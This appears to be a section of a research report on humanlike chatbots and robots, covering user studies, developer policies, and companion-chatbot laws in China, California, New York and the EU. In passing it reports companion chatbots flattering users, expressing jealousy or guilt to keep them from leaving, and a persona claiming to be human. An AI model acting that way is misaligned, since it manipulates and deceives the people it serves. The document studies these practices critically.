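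*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, recommends that the chatbots stay warm but be honest about not being human, and that they never show jealousy or distress when a user leaves. It also recommends letting users delete a chatbot's memories of them. These changes would preserve some of the comfort while removing the pressure to stay that the audit of companion apps found.

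### An assistive robot that explained itself

The most relevant robot experiment changed a robot's words but not its humanlike body. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023) showed 147 mothers a video of the humanoid robot Pepper screening a pregnant woman for depression. The robot classified her as high risk using data from her phone, a questionnaire and her tone of voice. It recommended an appointment with a doctor, and she refused.

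The researchers separately varied how humanlike Pepper sounded and how transparent it was. The more humanlike version spoke in the first person and claimed emotions, as in "I'm happy to see you today". The plainer version avoided referring to itself as an independent agent and instead said "it's good that you came today". The more transparent version of each also explained what data it used and how it reached its conclusion, with a chart of the factors behind its first assessment.

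Neither the humanlike wording nor the transparency had a clear effect on how human the robot seemed or how much viewers trusted it. The wording also made no detectable difference to whether viewers agreed with the robot's recommendation. Transparency increased agreement (*d* = 0.46), but this result comes from an exploratory analysis, and comparisons between the four individual versions were inconclusive.

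This suggests that a robot can explain its machine nature without losing whatever people like about its human appearance. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.46 or larger between the two kinds of wording. Zhong and colleagues also think Pepper's fixed body may largely determine how human it seems, and a larger sample might have shown an effect of transparency on human likeness.

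The explanations did more to make people feel informed than to help them understand. Viewers who heard them were more likely to say that the robot's reasoning was clear, but only 28 of those 75 people mentioned that the robot had used the woman's tone of voice, compared with two of the 72 who heard no explanation. The explanations didn't significantly reduce false beliefs about what else the robot had used.

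The robot's advice was sensible here, so greater agreement with it was probably a good thing. Greater agreement would be worrying if the robot were wrong, but nobody tested whether the same explanation would also persuade people to accept a bad recommendation.

### What makes a plain chatbot seem human

A chatbot has no body, but some of its humanlike qualities are just as hard to remove. Users in the ten-country study most often mentioned how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood them and how quickly it replied. A developer could make a chatbot seem less human by making it worse at following the conversation, but that would also make it less useful.

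The people who edited replies for *Dehumanizing Machines* had the same difficulty. Some thought responding to the user at all was humanlike, but they kept the response because it was useful. Their standards also depended on what they were used to. One marked "Great!" as humanlike but added that it didn't seem very human, because so many AI systems open with phrases like that. A list of banned phrases could therefore become outdated as people get used to chatbots.

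People may also become more likely to see a machine as human as they use it more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people who were more familiar with language models and used them more often were more willing to attribute some consciousness to them. Frequent use may cause this, or people who see a mind in the machine may use it more. Either way, a plain introduction on the first day might do little to stop people from seeing the machine as human.

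Removing every humanlike cue would still leave an important source of trust in place. In the experiments by Kadambi and colleagues, a chatbot's competence predicted how much people trusted it but did not predict how human it seemed. A developer who removed all the warmth would still have a chatbot that sounded knowledgeable, which is hardest for users to deal with when the chatbot is wrong.

### Reducing reliance directly

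Marking doubtful answers may do more to stop people from following wrong ones than toning down humanlike cues. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It marks 30 answers as uncertain, and 15 of those are wrong. A user who checks only the marked answers will find 15 of the 20 errors, while a user who checks 30 answers at random will find about six. This advantage disappears if the chatbot expresses doubt at random.

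This approach conflicts with strict de-anthropomorphizing. The participants who rewrote replies often deleted expressions of uncertainty because doubt seemed human. Some thought even "Confidence: 100%" implied that the system could judge how likely it was to be right. But participants also added uncertainty to opinions that the chatbot had presented as fact. A developer can avoid some of this conflict by using impersonal wording, such as "studies disagree" instead of "I'm not sure". The wording also has to suit the audience. *Humanizing Machines* cites research in which "maybe" seemed polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans.

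Chatbots could also prompt users to check answers. According to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre for practical ethics, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may not be enough to protect people. The same notice appears under every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong. In the health experiment described earlier, people who used a button to check false answers trusted them less, but a small warning icon alone didn't reduce trust.

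Designers can also give a machine an openly non-human character. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, many of the professionals interviewed saw little risk of emotional dependence on Wysa, a mental health chatbot, because its replies felt impersonal. Some worried more about the humanlike companion Replika. These are expert opinions about two products that differ in many ways, and the study didn't measure whether users became dependent.

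People still see a personality in machines with a non-human character. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites a manufacturer's survey of 8,000 owners of robot vacuum cleaners. More than half had named the machine, and 63% of those said it had a personality. Dregger and colleagues propose that designers treat artificiality as a personality trait, alongside traits such as honesty and humour. A standard questionnaire about human personality worked poorly in one of their experiments, which supports the idea that a machine's character need not copy a person's.

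Making a machine seem artificial doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on it either. People in the drone experiment often deferred even to a motionless machine that gave its verdicts in text. A non-human character may be a reasonable protection against attachment, but it offers only weak protection against bad advice.

### What developers want their models to be

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI describes a default ChatGPT that is warm and helpful but doesn't try to form emotional bonds with users. The company rules out giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these could encourage confusion and unhealthy dependence. But ChatGPT can still be polite in some ways, such as by apologizing.

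The company's formal guidance has since become more general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the rules for its models around five values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about a model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. The document now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

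General values may help a model handle situations that no rule covers, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can test whether a chatbot claims to have had a childhood, but deciding whether it shows the right amount of care takes judgement. The change may be modest in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and effect.

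In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind tried a stricter approach. DeVrio and colleagues summarise the researchers' four rules for a dialogue system as no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, and no claim to be human. The rules predate Gemini, Google's current family of models, so they don't show how Google wants Gemini to present itself. They would have prevented most of the false claims in the taxonomy of chatbot expressions, but a ban on opinions is hard to apply when someone asks which of two essays is better.

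Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has made the most prominent case for restraint. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) warns about what he calls seemingly conscious AI. He expects many people to believe that such systems are conscious, whether or not they are, and to campaign for their rights and even citizenship. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that companies should build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI", doesn't claim feelings such as shame or jealousy, and doesn't arouse empathy by claiming to suffer.

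This proposal mainly addresses moral confusion, and it would do little for someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice without thinking it has feelings. It is also in tension with Microsoft's own product plans. *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals* (Nolan, May 2025) reported that Suleyman wanted Copilot to behave more like an empathetic companion. The two aims can be compatible, since a chatbot can be kind without claiming to suffer. But Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth predicted how human a chatbot seemed, so a warm Copilot would probably seem fairly human even if it denied having feelings. Suleyman opposes sexualised avatars, which he called "very dangerous" in comments that Fortune (2025) reported.

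Anthropic disagrees with Suleyman about what a model should say about its own mind. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, but leaves open whether Claude has feelings. Roth reports in *Microsoft AI head calls out Anthropic for acting like Claude is conscious* that Suleyman called such speculation "really, really dangerous".

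Surveys of experts give some support to each side. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that one would exist by 2100. If those estimates are right, Suleyman's rule would rarely suppress a true statement today but could often do so later in the century.

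## Laws and standards on humanlike machines

Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about what a chatbot should say about its own feelings, and lawmakers have begun to regulate such claims. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer children in New York a chatbot that claims to have human emotions. China has had national rules on humanlike chatbots since July 2026, and twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September.

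Most of these rules require notices, breaks, age checks or help in a crisis, and do not restrict humanlike design itself. Each measure acts at a different point between a humanlike cue and the harm that cue might lead to.

| What the rule acts on | Typical duty | Step it targets | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say that the chatbot is an AI | Mistaking it for a person | Little effect on people who already know |
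| Humanlike behaviour | No claims to have feelings, no flattery | The cue itself | Flattery distorts judgement, but a warm tone alone may not |
| Time and dependence | Reminders to take a break, an easy way to leave | Growing use and attachment | Pressure to stay prolongs conversations, but there is little evidence on reminders |
| Age | Parental consent, age checks | Who encounters the cue | The month-long trials involved only adults |
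| Crisis response | Spot suicidal messages and offer help | The last step before harm | Deaths are too rare for the trials to measure |

Crisis rules could save lives even if humanlike design doesn't hide a chatbot's risks, because they don't depend on what the user believes about the machine. Disclosure rules correct only the belief that the chatbot is a person. None of the typical duties in the table requires telling users how often a chatbot is wrong, so someone who knows it is software could still underestimate the risk of taking its advice about medicines.

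### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, adopted the Interim Measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these also involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules therefore cover a faceless companion that only sends text, but not a shop's chatbot with a human name and photo, and probably not the imitation financial adviser David. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han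 Kun, the rules target manipulation through simulated emotion, not a humanlike image in itself.

Companies must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if a user shows signs of dependence. They may not flatter users so much that it creates dependence and damages their real relationships, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. This would rule out most of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

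段 and colleagues argue that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent once they clearly know they are talking to a machine. The evidence for this is weak, since people in relationships with chatbots generally already know they are talking to one.

The service must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this among the duties towards dependent users, but the text of the rules applies it to all users. Few people will see the reminder, since even people with the engaging voice in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged about six minutes a day. Because only continuous use counts, someone who has ten separate 20-minute conversations in a day spends more than three hours with a companion without triggering it.

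In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China released draft interim measures on humanlike AI interaction services for public comment (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*). The final version is stricter for children but looser in several other ways.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction |
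| Minors | Emotional companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need consent for other services |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and prominent risk warnings |
| Users who say they will harm themselves | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and makes the same contact, but no human has to take over |
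| Pop-up saying that replies are AI-generated | At first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence | At signs of dependence |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The change for older users is the most debatable. The draft would have barred companies from selling an older widow a chatbot that imitated her late husband. The final text drops this ban, which may preserve a comfort for some people but expose others to very effective persuasion.

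The human takeover was probably dropped for practical reasons. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a suicidal user, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A false alert does little harm if the chatbot only shows a helpline number, but much more if the company calls the user's mother. The Measures require such a call only when the danger is clear, which should prevent many false alarms but will miss people who only hint at suicide. The requirement could also deter people who confide in a chatbot because they believe no human is listening.

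A $30,000 fine is small for a large company, but the authorities can also suspend a service. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a company has done this before listing its app.

### Twelve US states and California's SB 243

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare the American laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in effect, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also include protections for minors.

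Some laws go further. Washington's requires companies to prevent a chatbot from telling anyone it is human, which would cover a persona like "Big sis Billie". Colorado's restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as doctors, dietitians or lawyers. This restriction addresses masking more directly than most rules do, since a false job title gives people a specific reason to overestimate the advice.

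One such law is California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October 2025. It covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, limited video-game characters, and smart speakers that neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke emotion. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may also cover general assistants. The law firm ZwillGen reads it as applying to any AI system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs.

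If a 15-year-old in Fresno talks to a companion chatbot for seven hours, and the company knows her age, it must tell her that she is talking to an AI. After three hours and again after six, it must remind her that the chatbot isn't human and that she should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct.

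If she gave a false age and the company doesn't know she is a minor, she loses those protections. The company then has to say that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled. It must still warn all users that companions may not suit some minors. In either case, it must have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and for referring her to a crisis service if she talks about killing herself. If a violation injures her, she can sue for the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

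SB 243 does not stop a companion chatbot from telling users that it missed them or complaining when they leave. An earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. Another version, described in a later legislative analysis, required independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Lawmakers dropped all three requirements. From July 2027, companies will instead report how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in danger or if the software gets better at noticing them.

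The reasonable-person test also does little to protect the users who are easiest to mislead, such as the man who set off to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie".

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using such chatbots. Connecticut has since adopted a similar approach, with a law that forbids companies to offer minors an AI companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain.

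Congress has considered going further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, proposed to ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also have made chatbots tell every user, at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes, that they are not human.

### New York's list of twelve features

New York was an early regulator. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots requires them to have a crisis procedure and to remind users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human, at least daily and in conversations longer than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates what chatbots say to minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously in June despite opposition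 from technology and business groups.

The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Eight concern humanlike or companionable behaviour:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting output as the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals
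- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions beyond what the user asked about
- using health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
- deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
- any other simulated companionship or deceptive design that the attorney general adds by regulation

The other four are promoting or facilitating self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safeguards; and sexual content.

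The experiments support the rule against sycophancy better than the rule against simulated emotion, because a chatbot's agreement distorted people's judgement more clearly than a warm tone did. There is a stronger case for restricting simulated emotion to prevent attachment, which relationship-seeking chatbots increased. But those studies were of adults, and the law protects children on the assumption that they are at least as susceptible.

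New York's restriction on memory could make a chatbot more dangerous. If a girl mentions on Monday that she is allergic to penicillin and asks about an antibiotic on Tuesday, the law, read literally, forbids the chatbot to use what she said on Monday. The chatbot would also have to disregard a suicidal remark from the night before, whereas Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require extra help for users who show repeated signs of crisis. New York's attorney general can issue regulations that may resolve this, but the statute has no exception for safety.

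New York's definition of deception is more protective than California's. It depends on whether output could deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", rather than on what a reasonable person would believe.

A company can keep offering the twelve features to adults only after using an approved method to establish that they are adults. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows is under 18. It also bars the company from offering the features to anyone whose age it hasn't checked, so a company can't avoid the rule by not asking. The company may accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and delete the information afterwards.

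The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, including general assistants as well as companions. It exempts customer service, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else, and businesses' internal systems. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

### The European Union's AI Act

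Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and other AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, did not postpone it, but did postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

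Article 5 has banned certain manipulative techniques since 2 February 2025, and the amendment did not change that date. The ban covers a technique only if it is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and if it distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that causes such harm.

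The requirement of significant harm excludes a good deal. In the experiment on goodbyes, a companion that hinted it had one more thing to say kept people for about 82 seconds longer than a polite one did. If that happened every day for a year, it would take up

82 × 365 ≈ 29,900 seconds,

or a little over eight hours. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate, but a regulator would have difficulty showing that eight lost hours in a year are significant. A companion that isolated a depressed user or talked them out of their savings would be a much stronger case. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

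European authorities also use other laws. Italy's data protection authority imposed a €5 million fine over Replika, according to 段 and colleagues, who also note that some members of the European Parliament have pushed to classify AI companions as high-risk. That classification would require measures such as risk management and human oversight, but not before the postponed dates.

### Principles and standards for robots

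Robots face fewer rules about how human they may seem. The British principle against exploiting vulnerable users through deceptive design, which Bryson helped to write, has no legal force and addresses appearance only where it deceives. Under the commentary on the principle, a robot may give an impression of intelligence as long as people can find out what it is. A household humanoid with a kind face would easily comply, since its owner already knows it is a machine, even if the face makes the owner forget how heavy the robot is.

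In BS 8611, a voluntary guide to ethical robot design first published in 2016, the British Standards Institution treats both deception and unnecessary anthropomorphism as hazards. It advises makers to avoid misleading people through a robot's behaviour or appearance.

Safety standards mostly address physical hazards. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, covers dangers such as collisions and instability. ISO has also been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must balance actively, including two-legged ones. These robots need their own standard partly because they can fall when switched off. China published a framework of standards for humanoids and other embodied AI in 2026. 段 and colleagues say it ranges from components to applications, safety and ethics, and they list collision protection and emergency stops among the physical problems these robots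 raise.

These safety standards can reduce the actual risk, but they are not designed to test whether a humanlike face leads people to underestimate that risk. A robot could meet every limit on force and speed, and its owner could still badly misjudge the hazards that remain.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires makers of machines with some autonomy and self-evolving behaviour to adapt them, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people, for instance through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to communicate what they are about to do. The regulation thus treats humanlike cues as a possible safety feature, but it barely addresses eyes that are only decorative.

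段 and colleagues report that China's draft regulations on digital humans would require an avatar to carry a prominent label identifying it as a digital human throughout its use. They doubt that giving a companion a body always increases the emotional risk, because a companion without one leaves more to the user's imagination.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

American rules on what chatbots say may not survive if chatbot output counts as speech under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel expression. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, when Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case on free-speech grounds.

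Conway accepted part of Character.ai's argument. She ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller had once been allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which have constitutional protection. Conway said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive in the same way, and she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage.

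This decision is narrower than a ruling that chatbot output isn't speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage", which left the company free to try again with better arguments.

Conway also ruled that the app could be a product under product liability law, which makes manufacturers responsible for defects. This applied only to claims about the app's design, not to claims about ideas or expressions in it. The design choices she listed included the lack of age checks and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms. The ruling therefore treats a chatbot's stutter more as a possible product defect than as expression.

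Design and expression are hard to separate, though. Typing dots are clearly design. A character's request to "come home" looks like expression, but designing characters to be romantic made such a request more likely.

Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory", and its brief argues that she broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The conservative think tank AEI also argues that the decision was mistaken in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Two digital-rights groups, CDT and EFF, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

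By contrast, the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says the case opened the way for courts to treat AI as a product, which would give injured people a clear route to compensation.

If higher courts decide that chatbot output is speech, some of the five kinds of rule would be easier to defend than others. American courts are usually more tolerant of required statements that are factual and uncontroversial, and "this is an AI" is clearly factual. New York's restrictions on opinions and flattery would be harder to defend because they depend on what the chatbot says.

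A federal judge blocked Colorado's mandatory notices to minors about the health effects of social media (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). Another blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can be harmful (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). In February 2026, a court also blocked a Virginia law limiting children's social media use (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*).

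States have won in more recent rulings. In June an appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors, a decision that Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, attribute to moral panic. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, then refused to block California's limits on "addictive feeds". Most of these early rulings decided whether a law could operate while a case continued. A feed that selects other people's posts also differs from a chatbot that writes its own text.

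A lawsuit over New York's SAFE for Kids Act could indirectly cause problems for the state's chatbot law, which takes its age-checking methods from that act. The chatbot law has its own fallback standard, however, if the act's regulations aren't in force. NetChoice, a technology trade group, filed the suit in November 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It has also challenged the state's compulsory warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes these warnings as forcing websites to speak for the government.

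### Arguments for and against restriction

The case for restriction is strongest for children. Announcing the New York law, Hochul said that nobody should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. No trial has shown how years of such use affect a child, and supporters of restriction reasonably argue that companies shouldn't sell companion chatbots to children to find out.

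Lawsuits are an alternative to detailed rules. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the case could give other plaintiffs a model and show lawmakers which practices to ban. One advantage of liability is that nobody has to define flattery in advance. But it usually works only after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiffs then have to prove that the chatbot contributed. That is difficult for a teenager's family, for example, if the teenager had other troubles.

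Opponents object to the burden on adults. Someone in New York who wants to discuss depression with a warm chatbot may first have to prove their age, and people with a lot to hide may be the least willing to do that. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, called an earlier version of the bill an "unworkable ban" and argued that it should apply only to children under 13. That limit would have excluded both Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

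Age is a rough measure of vulnerability. 董 and 汪 (2026), who submitted their critique of China's rules before the final version appeared, object to identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose considering mental condition as well. Mental condition would describe Thongbue Wongbandue's vulnerability better than his age does, but a company would have to learn about its users' mental health to protect them, which creates another privacy risk.

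Vague definitions are a further problem. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether a chatbot could still tell a student "That's a smart question". An earlier draft restricted only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final law has no such limit. It also doesn't specify whether each reply is a separate violation. If it were, and one reply in 10,000 were too flattering, a million replies to minors would expose a company to penalties of up to

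100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million.

A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot curt with all teenagers or by excluding them. Stanciuc reports an industry warning that teenagers could lose access to tutoring tools. An open-ended tutor might not be exempt, because the exemption for research and technical help covers only chatbots that cannot discuss anything else. Lonely teenagers might also lose some comfort, although the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes from adults.

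Countries may reasonably weigh these costs differently. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) contrasts American and Chinese approaches. The American approach leaves relationships with AI to individual choice and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese one also protects social relationships and values. The comparison is based on China's draft rules and the earlier laws in New York and California. New York's second law weakens the contrast because it restricts a chatbot's claims of friendship even when nobody is in danger. China's final rules still let adults have a virtual partner.
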